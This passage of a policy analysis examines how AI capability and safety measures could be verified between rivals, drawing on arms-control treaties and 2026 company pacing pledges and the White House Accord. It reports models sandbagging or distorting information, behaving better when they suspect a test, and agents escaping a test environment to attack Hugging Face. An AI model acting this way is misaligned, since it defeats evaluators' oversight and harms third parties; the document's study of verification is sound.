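If rivals gave their scores to a trusted third party, the evaluators checking those scores could report to it in confidence. The third party would also need the right to choose the evaluators and decide what access they get, which no company has yet offered.

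### What a rival can measure without consent

If a model's weights are public, a rival can download it and test it on its own computers without the developer's permission. The developer can't watch the test or substitute a different model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations of Chinese models that METR carried out in 2025 without the companies' involvement. Two covered DeepSeek models, and the third covered models from both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family.

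These tests give a lower limit on what the developer can build, since it may have a better model that it hasn't published. They also favour American evaluators, who can download Moonshot's Kimi K3, while Chinese evaluators can test GPT-6 Astra only through whatever access OpenAI gives customers. Coordinated pausing would end even the tests of open models, because developers could no longer publish the weights of their most capable systems.

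Large data centres are also hard to hide. Harack and colleagues think that satellite images and intelligence work can give a rough picture of a country's investment in chips and power. Krawec suggests studying whether radar and heat images could help estimate how much energy a site uses.

If each chip, with its cooling and other equipment, needs 1.5 kilowatts, a site that uses 150 megawatts could hold about 100,000 chips. A rival could compare this estimate with the number the owner declared and challenge a false declaration. A site with 5,000 chips would use only 7.5 megawatts, which would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary industry. Even at the large site, an outsider couldn't reliably tell whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers, so they couldn't confirm a promise about how the owner uses them.

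### When the test result itself is distorted

A score can be wrong even when an honest tester has the right model. A developer that wants to stay below a cap has a reason to make its system underperform, and some systems behave differently when they detect a test. This especially affects safety measures, which use good behaviour in a test to predict good behaviour elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a study with Apollo Research, measured how often models deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to their task. Training against this behaviour cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models sometimes suspected that they were being tested, and The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that this suspicion made them behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore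 disappear outside tests.

Evaluators can ask developers for information that would reveal a distorted result. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered a checklist about the model and its training. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence in the results, and an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning suggested the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. A hostile government would have less reason to trust such answers unless inspectors could compare them with the developer's internal records.

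Low scores are harder to trust than high ones. A system that solves a hard problem without cheating must be able to solve it, but one that fails may not have tried, or the tester may have used it badly. This is a problem for a capability cap, because developers prove their compliance with low scores.

### Which measures are easiest to check

The table orders the main measures from easiest to hardest to check. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, made on the assumption that the rival may be trying to cheat. The measures that are easiest to check reveal the least about unreleased systems.

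| Measure | Ease of checking | What the check requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of open-weight models | Easy | A download and enough chips to run the model | Better models that the developer has not published |
| Capability of other released models | Fairly easy | A customer's access | Unreleased models, and abilities that the developer blocks for customers |
| Size and power use of large data centres | Fairly easy | Satellite images and public records | Small sites, and how the owner uses the chips |
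| Number and location of chips | Moderate | Inspectors and cameras, or more secure chips | Chips missing from the first count |
| ECI score or time horizon of unreleased models | Hard | Evaluators with wide access inside the company | Models that nobody mentions, and deliberate underperformance |
| AI research automation | Hard | Internal records and free access to staff | Work that the company leaves out or classifies differently |
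| Training compute | Hard | Complete chip logs, and a trusted data centre or new hardware | Runs split between undeclared sites |
| Safety level | Very hard | Access to models, safeguards and staff, and agreement on acceptable risk | Unknown failures, and models that behave well only in tests |

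## What earlier arms agreements measured

Negotiators of arms agreements could not measure the danger they feared, such as defeat in a war, so they limited something they could count that contributed to it. The measures used in four of these agreements were warship tonnage, kilotons of explosive power, the number of warheads and the number of centrifuges. Every measure left something out, and the parties usually took advantage of the omission.

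### Ship tonnage in the Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 five naval powers agreed to stop racing to build battleships. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets the totals they agreed to.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
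| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty limited new capital ships, the largest gun-carrying warships, to 35,000 tons each. Since a ship's weight depends on its load, the treaty defined a "standard displacement", which included crew, ammunition and food but not fuel. It also defined a ton as 2,240 pounds. Finished ships kept the ratings their own navies had given them, which avoided a quarrel over remeasuring them but left their figures less comparable.

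Each country reported the tonnage of its own new ships, and nobody inspected them. Coe and Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that inspectors were unnecessary because capital ships were huge, took years to build and stood in open shipyards where spies could see them. But spies could not detect small excesses over the tonnage limits. Italy's Zara-class cruisers displaced 11,326 to 11,712 tons, 13% to 17% above the 10,000-ton limit. The British Admiralty thought such cheating was marginal because "large excess would be readily detected".

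Navies also interpreted the rules loosely. The treaty let them add 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against air and submarine attack. The US Navy applied this allowance to two carriers it was still building, which reached about 36,000 tons although their limit was 33,000.

The largest gap was in smaller warships. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval-history blog, recounts that Britain said it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire. This was far more than the United States or Japan would accept, so the negotiators dropped any limit on the total and limited only the size of each cruiser and its guns. According to *Treaty Cruiser*, a reference article, navies then began a new race to build cruisers up to the permitted size.

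The treaty had no court to settle disputes. A country could call a conference if changed circumstances affected its security, and the United States had to convene one after eight years to consider new technology. At a 1930 conference in London, the main naval powers closed some of the treaty's gaps. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the new limits on total destroyer tonnage as 150,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 105,500 for Japan. No destroyer could exceed 1,850 tons, so a navy couldn't build a larger ship and call it a destroyer.

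Japan left the naval treaty system because it no longer accepted a smaller navy, and better counting could not have prevented that. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan's delegates walked out of the next London conference on 15 January 1936. The Washington treaty expired at the end of that year. Coe and Vaynman still credit the naval treaties with holding down spending on large warships for more than a decade, although other kinds of arming continued.

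### The 150-kiloton limit and the quarrel over yields

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, banned underground tests of nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It did not limit the number of tests, so both countries continued to develop warheads below the limit. The limit took effect only in March 1976, and the United States carried out several larger tests shortly before then. A second treaty extended the limit to explosions for civil purposes such as excavation, which could otherwise have served as disguised weapons tests.

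Each side estimated the other's yields from distant seismic readings, using a formula of the form

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield).

The constant a depends on the rock. The hot rock beneath the American site in Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the older, colder rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion at the Soviet site produced a larger signal than one of the same size in Nevada. If b is 0.8 and an analyst sets a too low by 0.3, the estimated yield will be about 2.4 times too high, and a legal test of 150 kilotons will appear to be 356 kilotons.

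From 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists thought the estimates failed to allow properly for the rock. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit. The treaty required the two sides to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests, which would have helped to settle how to correct for the rock. But the exchange would begin only after ratification, and the United States would not ratify until verification improved, so the dispute delayed the exchange.

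In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured the yield of an American nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured that of a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. They placed cables in holes near the bomb. The shock wave crushed each cable from the end nearest the explosion, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the yield. Both sides could compare this figure with the yield they calculated from seismic readings of the same explosion, and so check their formulas.

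A new protocol in 1990 allowed such measurements at any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and the treaty entered into force that December. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last test, and the United States stopped in 1992, so there was little time to test the improved rules in practice.

The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because designers could not predict yields exactly. Critics often worry more that governments tolerate too much. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, argues that Washington usually avoids accusing other states of violations to protect the negotiating process. In the test-ban dispute, Washington made the opposite mistake by accusing a rival on the basis of doubtful estimates.

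### Warheads and launchers in the START treaties

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I (1991), limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 warheads each on no more than 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. Countries can count missile silos using satellite images, but the images don't show how many warheads are inside a missile. The treaty therefore assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and every missile of that type counted as carrying that many.

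The rules for bombers were more generous. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. Most American bombers with such missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry 20, so each side could have more weapons than the official count. The limit still mattered, as *The IAEA Solution* notes, because arsenals that had grown for most of the Cold War fell to about the permitted level.

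New START (2010) limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and counted the actual number on each missile. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the covered objects at its tip without seeing their design. But each bomber counted as one warhead, and warheads in storage did not count. A country could therefore meet the limit by taking warheads off its missiles and keeping them ready to put back. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that the treaty also did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons or some of Russia's new systems when the parties extended it for five years in 2021.

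A standing commission of the two countries could discuss disputes but not impose a resolution. Russia objected that the United States had stopped counting 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 bombers after altering them in ways it might be able to reverse. The commission never settled the dispute. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

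### How the Iran deal produced a one-year breakout time

In 2015 Iran and six other countries agreed on limits to Iran's nuclear programme. American officials judged the limits by breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, compared with about 90% for a weapon. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium compound (about 203 kilograms of uranium) and use no more than 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that enrich it.

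None of these limits alone would have provided a one-year breakout time. The table gives rough breakout times from the standard formula for enrichment work, assuming 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb and 0.9 units of enrichment work per centrifuge per year. The times exclude how long it would take to rearrange the centrifuges.

| Centrifuges in use | With 840 kg of uranium at 3.67% | With 203 kg of uranium at 3.67% |
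|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 months | 6 months |
| 5,060 | 4 months | 12 months |

These figures roughly match the official American estimates, which were two to three months before the deal and at least a year under it. A large stock of uranium enriched to 3.67% matters so much because most of the work of making it weapons-grade is already done. Newer centrifuges do several times as much work as older ones, so for most of the first ten years the deal allowed Iran to produce enriched uranium only with its oldest type.

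The year did not include the time Iran would need to build the bomb itself, and the deal did not limit missiles. Coe and Vaynman point out that monitoring covered reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Inspectors could ask to visit other suspicious sites, but a dispute over access could take 24 days to resolve.

A joint commission dealt with disagreements about the count. It decided, for instance, that uranium Iran could not recover from waste did not count towards the 300-kilogram limit. In 2016 Iran twice slightly exceeded a separate limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, and sent the surplus abroad. The deal began to break down in 2018, when the United States left it even though inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Iran exceeded the uranium limit the next year, and by 2023 American officials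 put its breakout time at less than two weeks.

### Why monitoring can make an agreement impossible

Most rivals never agree to have their arms counted. Coe and Vaynman argue that one reason is that inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also learn things that would help their own country in a war. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. An agreement needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

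Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that monitors it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state will comply if

(q + d(1 − q)) × S ≥ qG − c.

Here q is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that monitors detect an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the most the agreement can offer the state for complying, G is what the state would gain from new weapons, and c is the cost of the effort.

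Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 10, G is 30 and c is 1. If q is 0.1, monitors need to detect only 11% of unsuccessful efforts. The figure rises to 38% when q is 0.2 and 71% when q is 0.3. If the state could not safely allow monitoring that detects more than half of these efforts, an agreement would be possible in the first two cases but not the third. A technology that a cheater can develop quickly is therefore harder to limit.

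Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring reveals nothing else of military value, an agreement is always possible, even when cheating is very tempting. The design of inspections is therefore very important. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of air and land forces partly because inspectors would discover how few supplies it had, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1990s, Iraq blocked inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces because the United States was trying to overthrow him and could use what inspectors learned about his security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which Iraq did not have.

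In negotiations with the Soviet Union over the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. The final arrangement included a sensor at a missile plant that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

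Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their three groups of cases account for about 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, though the trade-off may not have caused all of it. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, and Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, treats proof of compliance as a technical challenge separate from whether adversaries want to negotiate at all. Japan's departure in 1936 and America's in 2018 support that distinction.

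### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A leader might also offer its rival something in exchange for holding back. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models such a bargain between two states developing AI. In each period, a state that does research may make a discovery, which brings immediate benefits. The state may also cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage.

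Under the bargain, the lagging state stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one it has already tested, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the agreement, both resume racing. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but gets a growing stock of safer technology without paying for research. The leader loses some of its commercial advantage but no longer has to fear that the laggard will overtake it or cause an accident.

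In one numerical example, the bargain works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to win, and at three or more, the leader is too safe to have much reason to share. If the harm from losing the race falls from 4 to 1 in the model's units, the bargain fails at every gap, because the leader has less reason to prevent a race. High stakes can therefore make the bargain possible, provided that the everyday benefits of AI are neither too small nor too large.

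Paying a rival to stop racing may fail where sharing knowledge with it works. A leader that pays but shares nothing will pull further ahead until the rival is no longer a threat, and then stop paying. The rival can foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the rival close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing.

Stafford and Trager compare their bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and were to receive help with civil nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. However, alliances also discouraged countries from building them, and some studies cited in their draft found that countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. Knowledge from supposedly harmless AI research could similarly help a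 laggard build a dangerous system.

A larger limitation for two states trying to slow the frontier is that the bargain stops only the laggard, while the leader continues to advance towards transformative AI. The model also assumes that both sides know what a unit of knowledge is. Stafford and Trager leave this measurement problem open, but suggest that a leader could avoid counting discoveries by handing over everything it had discovered before a certain date.

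### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Giving up AI software is harder to verify than giving up a warship. The Washington Naval Treaty required navies to sink surplus ships, break them up or turn them into targets, but a developer could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy. Chips are a closer equivalent to ships, but ordinary businesses use them too. Aircraft factories also served civilian customers between the wars, and the great powers failed to agree on limits for air forces because they could not separate civil from military production.

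AI capability also differs from a stockpile of similar weapons. Under New START, a country that hid 50 extra warheads would have exceeded its limit by about 3%, with little effect on the balance of power. One hidden AI system above a capability limit could matter more than all the permitted systems together. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of zero nuclear weapons requires closer monitoring than a limit of 100, because a few hidden weapons change the balance much more when the limit is zero.

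The third difference is that progress in AI can speed up further progress. A hidden battleship did not help build the next one. If a hidden AI system makes its owner's research 20% faster, the owner gains another month's lead every five months, and more if the improved systems add to the speedup. Inspectors therefore have less time to respond than the naval powers had. A treaty also can't easily restrict developers to old algorithms as the Iran deal restricted Iran to old centrifuges.

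### Which lessons survive

The Joint Verification Experiment is probably the most useful precedent for AI. Two countries could each choose a model and test both models with both sides' methods. If the two methods gave the same model different scores, the countries would know that at least part of the disagreement came from the tests, before either had accused the other of breaking a limit. They should do this before ratifying an agreement, since the test-ban treaty delayed its exchange of data until ratification, which took 16 years. One experiment would not be enough, because a new kind of model might require a new calibration, whereas the rock under a test site stays the same.

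Negotiators would also need a definition as specific as that of standard displacement, covering the test harness, and a date for revising it. Eight years between reviews was reasonable for battleships, but AI benchmarks become too easy much sooner. The parties could let existing models keep their old scores after a revision, as old ships kept their ratings, so that a change in the test did not put a party over the limit.

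Developers would probably shift their efforts to whatever an agreement doesn't count. A limit on compute for pre-training might lead them to spend more on later stages of training, just as limits on battleships led navies to build cruisers. Several limits together would leave less room for this, so the Iran deal, which limited uranium stockpiles, enrichment levels and the number of centrifuges, is a better model than a single number. But each extra limit needs its own monitoring, which may expose more secrets.

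Like the missile-plant sensor, an AI test could reduce that exposure by reporting only whether a model was above the agreed limit. The sensor worked because the two countries already knew what a banned missile looked like and where it would leave the factory, but AI inspectors would first have to find the right model.

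## What AI companies have agreed to measure, and what holds them back

No AI company has accepted a limit as definite as the 35,000 tons the Washington treaty allowed for a battleship. During 2026 the leading American companies promised more outside scrutiny, and Anthropic delayed a model. But the companies did not agree on how to measure progress, and no measured result requires them to slow down together.

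### A pledge that depends on the lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A revised version took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

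The change protects Anthropic from being the only careful company, which is the worst outcome in the stag hunt. But it also makes the promise depend on the size of a lead that is hard to measure. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Three months of progress is about 3.5 ECI points at the recent pace, and the error in a leading model's score is about 3 points either way. Anthropic could have a typical lead without being able to show it, and a rival's unreleased model might already have erased that lead. If every company adopted the same condition, no company would have to pause in a close race.

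### The employees' letter

On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 within days. The signatories warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They said every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

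They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece 2026), but they did not ask for a pause.

The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

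The signatories agreed on less than the list of names suggests. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collected some of their added comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. People with such different views could sign because the letter left the choice of tools open.

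### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident in July, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet.

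He said he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger systems. Current models show these behaviors, and he thought studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. He called them the key to verifying any promise about pace, but he did not say what units companies should use to measure it.

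Rival executives answered the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI is also known as xAI, also expressed support. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If they did only that, customers would see slower progress while the frontier advanced as fast as before.

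Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because customers will not buy a dangerous product. Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, which fits his argument. The argument works best for harm to customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, most of them on a model that OpenAI had not released, and Hugging Face was not harmed by a product it had bought.

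### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
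- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent auditor or evaluator that also checks them;
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Two companies could therefore keep every promise in it and still produce results that nobody can compare. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to choose a shared measure. The Accord also leaves room for later laws.

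The Accord doesn't limit the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This may be why Zuckerberg, who saw no need for a general slowdown, could sign it and call it a significant step.

### What companies had done by December

The promises about outside scrutiny had produced more by early December than the proposals about speed.

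| Promise or proposal | Who made it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Anthropic has admitted a METR team; OpenAI has admitted four assessors on narrower terms |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | The six signatories of the Accord | Anthropic and OpenAI have named theirs; the Accord sets no common method |
| A waiting period before new models help with AI research | Anthropic | 14 days at Anthropic; Amodei wants 60 to 90 days in law |
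| Limits on pace agreed between companies | Amodei | Still a proposal |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that METR's team had started work and that Anthropic had also engaged SecureBio and Accenture. METR's team has six members. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He compared METR's team with the much larger resident teams that examine big banks, and expected it to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents.

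OpenAI presented its four assessments as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but he argues that the assessments fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-like access, which goes further than the Accord requires. OpenAI's announcement did not mention the pledge.

Anthropic has gone furthest in slowing itself down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He also said Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then. According to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, the company had also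 delayed using one advanced model internally and moved some staff from development to safety and security, with 100 more to follow.

Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work. If a company finished such a model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would leave it 76 days to use each one in research before the next arrived. A 60-day wait would leave 30 days, and a 90-day wait would leave none, so the company would always be doing its research with an older model. The voluntary rule is therefore much weaker than the one Amodei wants for everybody, although it is specific enough for evaluators to check.

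Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". At 14 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress is 1.6 points, about half the usual error in a single score. At double that pace, it would be 3.2 points. A rival could not confirm such a delay from Anthropic's published results and would have to rely on someone inside the company.

The delay didn't follow from a measured trigger either. After METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, METR's Ajeya Cotra said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy, as Mowshowitz records. Anthropic had promised its own analysis. Even if Anthropic reached the same conclusion, the threshold would bind Anthropic but not its rivals.

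Companies do not publish their figures in a common format. Anthropic has reported the share of its research that Claude leads and scores on its own version of the ECI. OpenAI has released figures on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next pieces of text. Developers divide text into pieces differently and may test on different material, so their perplexities are not directly comparable. Testing on the same secret text and adjusting for the size of the pieces would make them much more comparable, but perplexity would still be an imperfect guide to what a trained agent can do.

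### Whether secrecy rules out a common measure

Anthropic lists compute and training information among the things it cannot share publicly. It also withheld most of the best evidence behind METR's estimate of the company's pace. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose where its findings depended on removed material.

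Commercial secrecy therefore did not prevent a headline figure from being published. Competitors could not check it, but they might accept such a figure if they knew the evaluator had used the same method on them.

METR now has access inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could be well placed to produce such a pair of figures. So far, it has studied the pace of development at Anthropic and misaligned behaviour at OpenAI. Comparable figures would require both companies' consent, but neither would have to show the other its training methods.

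### What competition law forbids

American competition law is a bigger obstacle to agreements to slow AI development than to agreements to measure it. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could regard a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

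The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's September essay. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the companies in California on 18 September. The subscribers claim that the executives' statements amounted to an agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They must show that the companies made an agreement, and public support for an essay seems weak evidence of one, especially as Google has continued to release models quickly.

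Lawyers disagree about whether antitrust law would allow a real agreement between AI companies. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told Clubic that competition economists look first at whether a deal reduces output, whatever its purpose. He thinks the companies should have talked about developing safety procedures together, with slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the law protects restrictions needed for a legitimate joint project.

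By Bergmayer's reasoning, companies take less risk by using the same test than by promising to stop at a certain score. Each company could run the test, publish its result and decide alone what to do. Privately exchanging scores and release plans would be riskier, because competitors could use the exchange to coordinate without an explicit promise. An independent evaluator could reduce that risk by collecting the scores.

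Companies can also break the law if they use a safety standard to limit their efforts. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required, after they had worked together on the technology. AI developers could set a common minimum for safety, but they should not agree to stop there.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. He was right about the steps taken so far, since each company could admit evaluators or delay a model without a deal. A common trigger is different because it works only if each company expects the others to stop. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the Trump administration rejected the idea of a waiver, and Trump called fears of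 an AI takeover a "HOAX". A law that set the pace directly would avoid most of the problem, because companies could obey it without making a deal with one another.

### Fair scores, outsiders and publicity

Companies would also have to agree on a fair measure. Suppose, with invented scores, that developer A gets 90 for programming and 60 for laboratory science, while B gets 70 and 85. With equal weights, B leads by 77.5 to 75. If programming counts for 60%, A leads by 78 to 76. Neither would readily accept a formula that put it in the lead if the leader had to slow down first. They could avoid this dispute by setting a separate trigger for each dangerous ability, but they would still have to agree on the tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to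 measure.

A company outside the agreement can undo what the others achieve. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing its delay. The delay might still make Anthropic's next model safer, and Anthropic loses little by waiting six weeks if others follow, but it cannot set the pace of frontier development alone. Anthropic itself launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November before it paused further general releases of frontier models, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report.

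High scores are also good publicity. Google advertised that the last of its four models, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. If companies agreed on one prominent measure of capability, first place on it would be better publicity than first place on any of today's many rankings. That could strengthen the incentive to race, unless evaluators kept the exact scores confidential.

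Investors do not seem to reward only speed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay. The company had only just gone public and its shares had been volatile, so one morning's price is weak evidence of how investors would treat a longer pause.

### Whether pacing protects incumbents

Some critics think the leading companies want to slow down because they are already ahead. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the request for a waiver a pretext for building a cartel. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also objects that Amodei talks at length about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who could switch it off.

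Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, replies that Amodei made similar arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead, so he did not invent them to protect a lead. That helps answer the charge of bad faith, but a proposal can still protect incumbents even if it is sincere.

The effect on competition depends on the rule. A fixed ceiling would hurt the leaders most, while a halt for everyone would preserve their advantage. Musk's version, in which companies continue research but withhold the results, might favour incumbents even more. They could use their best models to build the next generation, while start-ups that rent models from them would have access only to weaker ones.

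The cost of compliance matters too. The rules that Anthropic proposed in June would have covered only developers that trained very large models and also met a financial test, such as more than $500 million in revenue. This would exempt most start-ups, but Lawfare notes that start-ups doubt such exemptions free them from extra costs. A revenue threshold could also exempt a company that has few sales but builds a dangerous system.

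### What state laws would make comparable

American states can require reports from companies that would not volunteer them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028.

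Companies reporting under the same law would share a legal definition of a serious incident, so a state could count incidents at different companies in roughly the same way. Annual audits would show which companies had missed a deadline or broken a promise. This would improve on the Accord, which lets each company choose its own evaluator and leave whenever it likes.

But an audit of whether companies follow their own plans would not show whose systems are more capable or safer. One company might promise to test every model for five dangerous abilities and another to test once a year for two, and both could pass. To compare the companies, a state would have to prescribe the tests, the software used to run them and how auditors report the results. Its rules would also have to cover unreleased models.

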